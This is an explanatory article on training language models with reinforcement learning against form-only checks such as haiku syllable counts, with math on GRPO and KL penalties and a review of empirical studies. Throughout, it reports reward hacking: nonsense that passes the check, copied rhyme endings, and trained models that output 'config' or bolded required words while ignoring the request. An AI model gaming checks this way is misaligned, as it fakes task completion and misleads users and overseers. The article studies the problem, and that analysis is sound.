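# Rewarding Creative Work with Reinforcement Learning When Only Its Form Can Be Checked

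## What can a program check in a creative work, and how is the check turned into a reward?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, something outside the model scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of language models use the method heavily for mathematics and programming, where scoring is easy because a program can compare the answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. These checks measure very nearly what people want.

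Creative work also has parts that a program can check. A sonnet has fourteen lines, a limerick rhymes in a known order, and a chess problem has to start from a legal position. Training needs a score for the whole work, including the qualities people read it for, but a program can score only the form.

### A haiku and its form check

Suppose a user asks for a haiku about a heron. The textbook rule in English is three lines of five, seven and five syllables. (Many poets who write haiku in English ignore it, but it is the rule that programs check.) A model might answer:

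> Grey heron standing.
> The river moves around him.
> He does not move yet.

A form check is a program that decides whether an output meets a stated formal constraint. For this poem it would run as follows.

1. Split the text at the line breaks. If there are not exactly three lines, fail it.
2. Strip the punctuation and split each line into words.
3. Look up each word in a pronouncing dictionary. The CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, a free one for North American English, spells words out in sounds, and "heron" comes out as HH EH R AH N. A syllable has one vowel sound, so two vowel sounds mean two syllables.
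4. Add up each line: 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 7, then five words of one syllable each.
5. Compare the totals with 5-7-5. Return 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.

Some existing systems check a poem's form by counting syllables. *LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023) is a set of test environments for AI agents that learn from verbal feedback. One environment has the agent write a haiku, a tanka (five lines, 5-7-5-7-7) or a poem in any other syllable pattern, then counts the syllables with the CMU dictionary and comments on each line. *HaikuS2S* (Sharma, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) generates haiku for a system that recites them aloud. Its program converts spelling to sounds, counts the vowels in each line, and prompts the language model for another poem until one fits the pattern.

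None of these checks tests whether the haiku is about a heron. A programmer could add a search for the word "heron", which would reject a haiku about income tax. But it would pass the same haiku with "heron" inserted, and fail a good poem that describes the bird without naming it.

### Other checks, and how they err

A program can check many constraints on text by counting and searching. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) presents 87 such constraints, 58 for testing models and 29 for training them, each with a short Python function to check it. Some are ordinary, such as staying between two word counts, using a keyword three times, or putting a given word at a given place in a given sentence. Others resemble word games, with one requiring a paragraph whose words contain only one type of vowel, another alternating odd and even syllable counts,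 and another a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters of the alphabet in order.

Designs and other works that are not prose or verse have their own checks, and *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* (2026) extends checking to music written as symbols. The most important feature of any check is the basis for its verdict.

| Constraint | What the program does | What the verdict rests on |
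|---|---|---|
| Length, required words, banned letters | Counts or searches | The text itself |
| Syllable pattern | Adds up the syllables in each line | A pronouncing dictionary |
| Rhyme | Compares the sounds at the line ends | Pronunciations, plus a definition of rhyme |
| Metre | Matches syllables to a pattern of stress or length | Pronunciation rules or a trained classifier |
| Code that draws a page or picture | Compiles or runs it | The compiler |
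| Chess position | Tests it against the rules | The rules of chess |
| Number of objects in a picture | Runs an object detector and counts | A trained vision model |
| Legible lettering in a picture | Runs text recognition and compares the words | A trained vision model |

Checks on the text itself seldom go wrong, apart from quibbles such as whether "heron's" counts as "heron". Checks on sound are harder, partly because pronunciation dictionaries can lack the names, coinages and rare words that poets like. For *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, Li, Jiang and Li (2026) had to patch the LLF-Bench haiku task so that a rule-of-thumb estimator counted the syllables of words missing from the CMU dictionary. Such estimators are easily wrong. One that counts groups of vowel letters, for example, gives "moved" two syllables. Other words have more than one accepted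 pronunciation. "Every" has two syllables in quick speech and three in careful speech, so the programmer has to choose one count or accept both.

Even experts disagree about what rhymes. Plecháč, Šeļa and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition*, had two experts mark the rhymes in 100 poems in each of seven languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect overlap, the English pair agreed at 0.88, and the other languages ranged from 0.86 (French) to 0.96 (Russian). Some of the disagreement was over imperfect rhymes such as "memory" and "amity", but more was over how far apart rhyming lines can be. One French annotator accepted pairs ten or even twenty lines apart, while the other never went beyond six. RhymeTagger, a program that learns which line endings recur together in a body of verse, reached 0.86 in English. It therefore agreed with an expert about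 as well as another expert did, which is the most anyone can ask of a rhyme check. Because experts disagree, a model trained on the check will learn one particular idea of what rhymes.

General language models were much worse at this check. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 0.57 and 0.67 on the English poems. They missed the rhyme between "praise" and "days", which are spelled differently, and grouped "she", "blue", "glide" and "alone" as rhymes because they share a final letter. These scores are old, since the models date from 2024 and early 2025. But Plecháč and colleagues attribute the errors to the models' lack of any representation of sound, and a text-only model still has to infer sound from spelling.

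Explicit rules avoid that problem. Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026), in *LLMs Got Rhythm?*, wrote a rhyme checker for Modern Greek, in which the sound "i" can be spelled half a dozen ways. Their program converts words to sounds, finds the stressed vowel and compares everything after it, across word boundaries when necessary. They report 100% accuracy, but that figure deserves some caution because the program also supplied the labels that counted as correct.

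Metre is also hard to check. Ottoman verse uses patterns of long and short syllables, and in *A Lattice-Based HMM Approach to Aruz Scansion of Ottoman Poetry* (2026), a syllable count alone picked the right metre for only 57% of lines, against 98% for a method that also modelled vowel length. For Arabic, Abbas, Fakih and colleagues (2026) used trained classifiers to evaluate their poetry generator in *Shaer*. The classifier for fine variants of metre was about 97% accurate, but it had no label for some variants and could judge only 3,379 of the 3,481 test requests. Used as a reward, it would mark down every correct poem in a missing variant. A consistent error like this does more harm in training than random noise, because the model can adapt to it.

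A model can also pass an accurate check by using a trick. *Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) asked models for a Chinese sentence that rhymed with a given one, and a program compared the pronunciation groups of the endings. Some models just copied the final characters of the given line. The copied endings were in the same pronunciation group, so the researchers had to forbid copying and disqualify it separately.

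### A generator that passes every time

No patch of that sort will fix the haiku check, because its result depends only on the number of lines and the number of syllables in each. "Standing heron grey" scores the same as "Grey heron standing" or any other line of five syllables.

Li and colleagues supply an unintended demonstration. They were studying how an agent can discover hidden requirements from feedback, and poetry was only one of their test tasks. Their method never reads the instructions for the poem. It guesses a syllable count for a line, fills the line with words drawn from lists sorted by syllable count, and keeps or drops the guess according to the environment's reply. A generator of this kind could produce, for instance:

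> Carbon the seven
> umbrella of Wednesday tax
> tractor cheese maybe

It passed both the haiku and tanka tasks in all 100 runs, testing fewer than four guesses on average for haiku. The best prompted language model, Qwen3-4B, scored 20% on haiku and 4% on tanka. This gap shows that the score can rank random words above a language model's attempts at a poem, but Qwen3-4B is small, so the gap doesn't show what leading models can do.

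Pardinas, in *Leveraging Human Preferences to Master Poetry*, lists toxic language, straying off topic, incoherence and broken syllable patterns as the faults of machine-written haiku. The form check catches the broken syllable patterns.

### From check to reward

The simplest way to use a check is as a filter. Sharma and colleagues ask for another poem until one passes. Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina send the model a list of its faulty rhymes and let it try up to fifteen times, which raised the share of valid Greek poems from 3.8% to 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both methods leave the model's weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning uses the result of the check to update the weights, so that the model's first attempts pass more often.

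In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program computes the reward by a fixed test. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, distinguishes rewards for matching a known answer, for code that runs correctly, and for obeying constraints on the output. The haiku check tests a constraint on the output. A reward based only on this check is a form-only reward.

The model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy, here one haiku. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began.

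A reward of 1 means little by itself. If the policy nearly always passes, another pass is no news. Older methods train a second network to predict the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, does without one: it samples several rollouts for the same prompt and compares each with the group. Each rollout gets an "advantage", its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

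A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation)

If the policy writes eight haiku about the heron and two pass, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73 for each passing haiku and (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58 for each failing one. Training then makes the passing haiku more probable and the failing ones less probable. A clipping rule limits how much one update can improve the training objective by changing any probability.

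Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout receives the same advantage, as in the algorithm in *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* In a passing haiku, a well-chosen verb and filler added to make a line seven syllables long both receive +1.73.

The sizes shift as the policy improves. Mroueh shows that when a share p of rollouts passes, a pass gets √((1 − p)/p) and a failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). With six passes out of eight, a pass gets about +0.58 and a failure about −1.73. Training therefore strongly reinforces rare successes early on and strongly penalizes rare failures later.

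If all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group, even though one may be a lovely poem and the other seven nonsense. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. The policy also learns nothing from a group with no passes, which is one reason to give partial credit. Pyatkin and colleagues, who sampled 16 rollouts per prompt, add up a weighted reward for each constraint met. *LyriCAR* (2025), a system for translating song lyrics, combines weighted scores that include syllable count and the similarity of neighbouring line endings. A haiku could earn a third of a point per correct line. Rewards would then usually vary even in groups without a full pass, although random words could earn partial credit as easily as a poem.

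The last ingredient is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from the original model, called the reference model. It is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy is to produce each output than the reference model is. A haiku that the policy writes ten times as often as the reference model contributes log 10 ≈ 2.3. GRPO multiplies this average by a weight β and subtracts the result from the quantity it maximises.

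Mroueh works out how the two forces settle. If each round of training finds the best policy exactly, the pass rate follows

p(next) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) · exp(−1/(β√(p(1 − p)))))

where p₀ is the reference model's pass rate and p the current one. Start at 25% with β = 1, and the formula gives 77% after one round and levels off near 81%. Halve β and the first round alone reaches 97%. Real training takes small, noisy steps and gets there more slowly. The direction is not in doubt, though: Mroueh proves that the pass rate ends up above the reference model's. Whether the penalty also protects the quality of the poems is a separate question.

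When every rollout in a group gets the same score, only the KL penalty still trains the model. The blog post *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes a small run in which the model collapsed into repetitive nonsense almost at once. The rewards stopped varying, so the advantages fell to zero, and the rest of the run only reduced the KL penalty.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure, or while harming it. Researchers generally consider verifiable rewards less prone to it than scores from a model trained on human preferences, but Mroueh cites work by Lambert and colleagues that found reward hacking on verifiable constraints when the KL penalty was weak. The haiku check can be hacked even if the program has no bugs. The nonsense line "tractor cheese maybe" earns full marks because all its words are in the dictionary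 and it has the right number of syllables.

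## Why would rewarding form alone lower quality?

Language models seldom write lines like "tractor cheese maybe", and training can only reinforce what the model samples, so a reward that gives such a line full marks does not by itself make the model write nonsense. The reward could still lower quality indirectly. It raises the probability of poems that pass, and since probabilities sum to one, other poems become rarer. Whether the average poem gets worse depends on which poems become more common and which become rarer.

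### Training without a KL penalty

Without a KL penalty, training maximises only the pass rate. A policy scores 1 whether it writes a thousand different fine haiku, repeats one fine haiku, or fills the pattern with random words. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this objective puts all the probability on the highest-scoring outputs and does nothing to preserve the original model's other properties. They add that even a perfect reward would have this fault, because nobody wants a model that can write only its single best text. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes mode collapse, the narrowing of a policy to a few outputs, to the objective itself.

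With a 0/1 check, many different poems earn the same top reward, and the objective doesn't determine which of them the policy will write. In practice, that depends largely on which kinds of poem it can write reliably. Suppose the policy writes haiku in two ways. Sometimes it chooses words freely and sometimes miscounts, and 60% of these poems pass. Other times it uses only one-syllable words, so it can count words instead of syllables, and 95% pass. The one-syllable poems earn a positive advantage more often, so training makes them more common. They aren't necessarily bad. "The grey bird stands still", for example, is a respectable first line. But the policy has given up words like "heron" and "river" for a higher pass rate, and the reward doesn't penalize that loss.

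Before developers trained on form checks, some ran into a similar problem when they used reinforcement learning to raise automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many short word sequences a text shares with a human-written one. Gârbacea and Mei (2022) report in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?* that the scores often went up while the text got worse.

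### The best policy under a KL penalty

The penalty changes the answer, and a few lines of algebra show how. Write π(y) for the policy's probability of producing output y, π_ref(y) for the reference model's, and r(y) for the reward. The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Both sums run over the same outputs, so they combine into one:

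−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets is nearly a probability distribution, except that its values do not sum to one. Dividing by their total, Z, fixes that and defines a new policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the optimal policy. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

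For a 0/1 check, the formula multiplies the probability of every passing output by exp(1/β), leaves the failing ones alone, and rescales so that everything sums to one. As β shrinks towards zero, the multiplier grows without limit and the probability of failing outputs goes to zero, leaving the reference model conditioned on passing. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proves this limit and notes that, among all policies that always pass, this one is the closest to the reference model in KL divergence.

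In this example, which uses invented numbers, a reference model writes good poems 62% of the time but gets the syllables right only 8% of the time. Its passing poems are mostly poor because it reaches the count by padding. With β = 0.5, the multiplier for passing poems is exp(2) ≈ 7.39, so their total weight is 0.08 × 7.39 ≈ 0.591. The failing poems keep their weight of 0.92, so Z is about 1.511.

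| Kind of poem | Reference model | Best policy, β = 0.5 | Limit as β approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, passes | 2% | 9.8% | 25% |
| Poor, passes | 6% | 29.3% | 75% |
| Good, fails | 60% | 39.7% | 0% |
| Poor, fails | 32% | 21.2% | 0% |
| **All passing** | **8%** | **39%** | **100%** |
| **All good** | **62%** | **49%** | **25%** |

The pass rate rises nearly fivefold, while the share of good poems falls from 62% to about 49%, then to 25% in the limit. The reward never favoured a poor poem over a good one that also passed, so there are three poor passing poems for every good one in all three columns. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that two outputs with equal reward keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference model, whatever the value of β. The share of good poems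 falls entirely because good poems that fail the check become rarer.

Whether training helps therefore depends on what the reader wants. Someone who insists on 5-7-5 has no use for a poem that fails the form, however good it is, so training helps that reader by raising the share of poems that are good and pass from 2% to 25%. A reader who would forgive a stray syllable is worse off.

The share of good poems falls linearly as the pass rate rises. In the example, 25% of passing poems are good, compared with 0.60/0.92 ≈ 65% of failing ones, so the share of good poems is 65% minus about 40 percentage points times the pass rate. Changing β changes the pass rate but not this relationship.

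The damage disappears if we choose different numbers. Suppose the reference model produces good passing poems with probability 0.06, poor passing 0.02, good failing 0.56 and poor failing 0.36. The pass rate is still 8% and the share of good poems still 62%, but now three quarters of the passing poems are good. With β = 0.5, the pass rate again rises to 39%, but the share of good poems also rises, to 66%. It approaches 75% as β approaches zero. Some checks plausibly work like this. Code that should draw a picture but does not run produces no picture, so rewarding code that runs discards nothing of value. A syllable count is less promising, because a haiku with eighteen syllables may be excellent.

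GRPO has a stronger effect than this because dividing by the standard deviation replaces the exponent 1/β with 1/(β√(p(1 − p))), from Mroueh's pass-rate formula. The new exponent is at least twice as large. At a pass rate of 8% and β = 0.5, the multiplier is about 1,600 instead of 7.39. A single round, solved exactly, would raise the pass rate to 99% and lower the share of good poems nearly to 25%.

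### When the policy cannot match the formula

All this assumes that training can reach any distribution, but Korbak and colleagues warn that a language model may not be able to represent π*. To write the usual poems except those with the wrong count, a policy would have to keep count while choosing each word. If it can't do that, the objective determines what it learns instead.

The objective falls short of its maximum by β times KL(π‖π*). Kruszewski and colleagues describe divergence in this direction as mode-seeking. The divergence is large when the policy writes things that π* almost never writes, such as failing poems, and modest when the policy only omits things that π* would write. Some developers set β to zero, which Kruszewski and colleagues say leaves no safeguard for diversity.

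A small β gives little protection, as the invented numbers show. At the common setting of β = 0.001, π* is practically the last column of the table. A policy that writes only the poor poems that pass scores 0.001 × log(4/3) lower than π* on the objective, or about 0.0003 of a point out of 1. If the policy counts perfectly when it pads but fails in slightly more than one in a thousand attempts at a good poem, the objective is higher without any good poems.

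Partial credit makes small differences in form matter even more. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that a fixed difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. With β = 0.001, if one poem earns 0.01 more than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by exp(10), or about 22,000. If the lower-scoring poem is the better one, it would have to be about 22,000 times as likely under the reference model to end up equally likely.

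Rewarding form alone can therefore lower quality in two ways. Selecting by form can exclude good work even when optimisation is perfect, and imperfect optimisation can also lower the quality of the poems that pass. The exact formula predicts no change among passing outputs, so a drop in their quality would suggest imperfect optimisation.

### The term that the reward leaves out

Bayes' rule gives another view of the same gap. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, split a prompt into a request x, such as "write a poem about a heron", and a constraint c, such as the 5-7-5 pattern. For a response y, Bayes' rule gives:

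p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect comparisons between responses. The form check directly substitutes for one of the two remaining factors, the probability that the response meets the constraint. A form-only reward omits the other factor, the probability of the response given the request alone.

The omission matters a great deal for the haiku. The heron poem and the nonsense poem both meet the constraint, so the first factor is 1 for each. Suppose a model given only the request assigns the heron poem's thirteen words an average probability of one in ten, and the nonsense poem's ten words an average of one in ten thousand. The second factor is then 10⁻¹³ for the heron poem and 10⁻⁴⁰ for the nonsense poem, a ratio of 10²⁷.

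A likely response isn't necessarily a good one. The most likely response to a request for a poem may be a cliché, and Yoon and colleagues found that rewarding likelihood directly produced long, repetitive text, so the reward they eventually built from this decomposition only requires likelihood to fall within a certain range. But a response that is extremely unlikely given the request usually doesn't answer it.

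In theory, the KL penalty restores the missing factor, because the formula for π* multiplies the reference model's probability by a term for passing, as Bayes' rule requires. According to *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), such a product is right only if the verifier's score equals the probability that the output is correct. A syllable counter meets that condition only if "correct" means having the right number of syllables.

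Developers normally give the reference model the whole prompt, including the constraint, so the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model's p(y | x, c) rather than its p(y | x). If the reference model already pads its lines when given a 5-7-5 constraint, the penalty encourages the policy to keep padding them.

Yoon and colleagues tested whether a stronger penalty would be enough. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on checkable constraints with seven values of β between 0 and 0.05, and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how well each response answered its request on a scale from 1 to 10. Raising β protected quality, but it did so by preventing most of the training. At β = 0.05, the rating was 3.98, the same as before training, and the share of prompts with all constraints met had risen only from 22.2% to 23.0%. We would expect this from the straight line in the worked example, although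 one small model is weak evidence for a general law.

### Sampling and discarding failures

Filtering, also known as rejection sampling, can sample from the limit of the formula, which is the reference model conditioned on passing, without any training. Korbak and colleagues describe it as the simplest way to do so. With a pass rate of 8%, it takes an average of 1/0.08 = 12.5 draws to get one pass, and 36 draws to be 95% sure of getting at least one.

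Filtering has the same selection effect. Only 25% of the poems that pass are good, the same share as in the limit of training. One draw in 50 gives a poem that is good and passes, and someone still has to recognise it.

Filtering does avoid the second route to lower quality, however, because it can multiply the probability of any poem by at most 12.5. If the reference model writes a certain kind of nonsense once in a million attempts, that nonsense can make up at most 12.5 in a million of the poems that pass the check. Reinforcement learning on the same check does not guarantee this limit once the policy strays from π*. Filtering also leaves the weights unchanged, so the model responds to requests for free verse as it did before.

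Training makes generation faster, since a policy that always passes needs one draw, while filtering needs 12.5 on average. This helps a lot when requests are frequent, and even more when passes are rare. If only one draw in a million passes, filtering is impractical. Plain GRPO with a 0/1 reward is too, because nearly every group of rollouts would contain no pass. A middle course is to fine-tune the model to imitate the samples that pass the filter. Kruszewski and colleagues show that this approximates the same target with the divergence reversed, which penalizes the model heavily for leaving out a kind of passing poem but only lightly for letting through some failures.

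Filtering the reference model's poems for correct form is a sensible baseline for judging form-only training. If the trained policy's passing poems are worse than the reference model's, training has lowered quality more than the constraint required.

### Paying for what can be measured

Economists have studied this problem in teachers' pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a dispute over tying that pay to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

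In the model, an agent divides effort between tasks, and an employer pays a wage that rises in a straight line with measured performance. Suppose that basic skills (task 1) are measurable, higher-order thinking (task 2) is not, and the teacher does some of both. The best rate of pay for measured performance is then a fraction whose numerator is

B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the teacher's cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which effort on task 2 raises the cost of further effort on that same task. The denominator is 1 plus a term that depends on the teacher's dislike of risk and the noise in the measurement.

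If the tasks compete for the same attention, C₁₂ is positive and the best rate falls. For example, if B₁ = B₂ = 1 and C₁₂/C₂₂ = 1/2, the numerator is 0.5. If the unmeasured task is instead three times as valuable, the numerator drops to −0.5, and the employer should discourage the measured task. If the tasks support each other, C₁₂ is negative and the best rate rises, which matches the second set of haiku numbers. Measuring more accurately doesn't solve the problem, because even a noise-free measurement, such as a bug-free syllable counter, only makes the denominator 1 and doesn't change the numerator.

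Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. They prove that the best contract of this kind pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder does not mind risk. The proof assumes that attention to punctuality and attention to the unmeasured part of the job are perfect substitutes for the builder, that the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, and that the builder will do a certain amount of work without any bonus. Under those assumptions, any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to put all of that attention into finishing on time and none into the unmeasured part.

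*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the lesson to AI, where focusing only on the measurable task may degrade performance on the unmeasurable one. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) adds that the structure of AI performance metrics is unusually transparent. For example, the developer of a haiku check can see from its code exactly what it doesn't measure.

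The analogy is imperfect because a language model does not tire and nothing in its training corresponds to a wage. The scarce resources here are the poem's seventeen syllables and the probability that the policy spreads over possible poems. The assumption about unpaid work carries over best. The reference model already writes reasonably well without a reward for form, as the builder does without a bonus, and a strong form reward puts that quality at risk. One of the economists' remedies, giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different workers, is hard to copy here because the same words have to supply both the syllables and the sense.

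### Maximising some of what matters

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a machine that maximises an incomplete goal for as long as it can. A person values several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The machine is given a proxy that covers only some of these attributes. They prove that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the machine could give up a little of that attribute to gain a little more of one in the proxy.

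That may still be worth accepting, but their main theorem gives conditions under which it is not. If pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute can fall low enough, the person's total utility ends up below any level chosen in advance, whichever algorithm the machine uses. In their example, a recommendation system has four goals (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community), but the proxy includes only the first two. Total utility rises for a while, levels off and then drops quickly.

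The theorem only partly applies to a haiku check. It needs a proxy that keeps increasing as the machine gives up other things, but once a haiku passes, losing its imagery cannot raise its score. The pass rate can still increase from 95% to 99% to 99.9%, however, and so can a weighted score over many constraints. The damage is also bounded, since the worst outcome is a bad haiku. Quality may still rise and then fall, as in the theorem, because early training on form may help a model that cannot count, while later training may do more harm than good.

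Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes fixed while the machine works. The KL penalty is a crude attempt at this because it resists changes in form as well as in everything else. The other is to keep revising the proxy, starting with whatever matters most at the time and switching or stopping before the trade-off turns bad.

Adding the missing attributes to the reward may not fix the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up Neth's objection that the earlier model covered only proxies with something left out. It studies proxies that include every attribute and get only their relative weights wrong. If people value 2a + b and the machine maximises a + 2b, it will tend to produce too much of b. One example is a restaurant system whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer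 satisfaction, and that could still end up sacrificing satisfaction entirely. A reward that adds a quality score to a form check could go wrong in the same way if the weights are off.

Cross and colleagues prove that such harmful proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one, and complete catastrophe requires a set of possible outcomes that they admit is unnatural. They advise limiting the optimisation itself, for instance with a quantilizer, which picks from a top fraction of the options instead of searching for the maximum. Sampling haiku and discarding the failures amounts to using a quantilizer with a fraction of 8%.

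## What do language models write when only form is rewarded?

The most direct evidence comes from instruction following. Researchers add checkable constraints to ordinary requests, train a model only on whether it meets them, and then examine its answers. Pyatkin and colleagues did this with Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model already trained on human-style preferences. They took requests from its earlier training data and added one or more constraints to each, drawn from their own list of 29 and the 25 in IFEval, an older benchmark. They then trained the model with GRPO, rewarding only form, and used 60,000 to 100,000 of these prompts in most experiments.

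They also built IFBench, a test with 58 constraints the model had never trained on, to see whether the skill would carry over. It did, but the model's general answers got worse.

| Test | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Constraints used in training | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | New constraints | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | How often a judge model prefers the answer to another model's | 33.5 | 21.3 |
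| GSM8K | School mathematics | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | Factual knowledge | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning tasks | 68.7 | 68.9 |

Knowledge and reasoning scores hardly changed, so the training had not damaged the model in general. The large drop was on AlpacaEval 2, whose requests are open-ended and have no added constraints. If the same happens with poems, a model trained on syllable counts could also get worse at free verse.

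In an extreme example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a model was given a word problem about how much a flower shop should cut its prices. It was also told to use "interview" at least five times, include the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", highlight at least six sections, and write at least 972 words. The model repeated those five words in bold and never mentioned a price or profit. The paper does not report how often such answers occurred, but the decline went beyond isolated cases. When GPT-4.1 rated how well answers met the request with the constraint removed, it gave the model higher scores before training than after, on both IFEval and IFBench.

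Some of that decline may be unavoidable. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Any model that obeys will write a worse recipe, and a judge who does not know about the rule will mark it down. They checked the IFBench prompts by hand to remove outright conflicts between constraint and request. However, three of the 29 constraints in the training list tell the model to copy text and *not* to answer or follow the request, so a model could learn from those examples to disregard requests.

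### Worse answers on prompts that already passed

Yoon and colleagues provide a better test of whether the constraints themselves cause the problem. They trained Tülu 3 8B, and they trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B both with and without reasoning before the answer. The training data had 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. The reward was the fraction of constraints met, and the KL weight β was 0.001. GPT-5.6 Sol again rated how well each answer met the request, from 1 to 10.

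Averaged over the five settings, the share of IFBench prompts with every constraint met rose from 26.98% to 44.93%. The quality rating fell in every setting, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96.

Quality fell by 1.26 points on average on prompts whose answers had passed even before training. These prompts are the most informative because a conflict between constraint and request cannot easily explain a drop when the earlier answer already met the constraint. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also predicts no change among passing answers, so the drop points to imperfect optimisation. This inference is not conclusive, since the formula applies to the training prompts and IFBench tests other constraints.

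The loss was larger, at 2.05 points, on prompts where the answer went from failing to passing. Some loss is expected on these prompts because the new answer follows a rule that the old one broke. The same researchers devised a modified reward that kept the loss to 0.28 points, but models trained with it learned to satisfy fewer constraints.

In one example, a model was asked to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. Before training, it wrote a sound three-sentence explanation, which passed and earned a 7. After training, it wrote only the word "config", which also passed but earned a 1. The model was also asked to define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. After training, it put "!?!?" in front of each term and defined none of them.

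Many other answers were also short. The average answer from Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning shrank from 485 tokens to 152. Its answers also became much less plausible as responses to the request. A form-only reward leaves out this factor in Bayes' rule, the original model's probability of the answer given the request without the constraint. The average log-probability per token fell from −1.50 to −5.91, which corresponds to a drop in the geometric mean probability per token from about 22% to about 0.3%.

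Losses were greatest for constraints on individual words, such as using only words whose length is a prime number. The models had been worst at these before training and improved most on them, and their answers became much shorter. This is probably because a longer answer has more chances to break the rule. If a model breaks it on one word in fifty, a hundred-word answer passes with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, and a ten-word answer with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Short answers therefore receive positive advantages far more often, even though the instructions don't ask for brevity.

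A language model's rating can differ from a reader's opinion. The judge must give a single number covering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity, and including "depth" favors longer answers. That could exaggerate the fall in ratings for answers that are merely concise, but it is unlikely to explain the fall for "config".

Yoon and colleagues also used three benchmarks that score answers against written criteria, including criteria no program could check. Form-only training improved the score in 14 of 45 comparisons with the original models. On one of these benchmarks, Tülu 3's score for useful and accurate answers fell from 58.89 to 49.99, while its score for format rose from 51.43 to 55.35. But Qwen3-4B with reasoning improved on six of its nine scores, while the smallest model without reasoning improved on none. Perhaps a model that can plan its answer sacrifices less content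 to form, but two sizes of one model family are not enough to establish that.

### Released models

Similar signs appear in released models. OLMo 3 is an open model family whose developers publish versions from successive stages of training. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of these versions, each pair taken before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The earlier version in each pair had been trained on preferences. In all three pairs, the later version met more constraints but gave worse answers. The reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so the form checks may not have caused all of the decline.

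The leading models tested answered requests well when there was no constraint. On one request, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 out of 10, averaged over three judge models. When also told to include exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00. The instruction allowed it to give its original explanation with five numbers included.

Across these models, those that met the most constraints tended to give the worst answers, and the quality of their answers dropped the most when a constraint was added. This is partly because a model that ignores the constraint can give its usual good answer and fail the check. The comparison also doesn't show how each company trained its model. It does show that a developer who looks only at constraint scores can miss the drop in quality. Artificial Analysis, a widely used tester of AI models, bases its rating of instruction following only on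 IFBench's constraint score.

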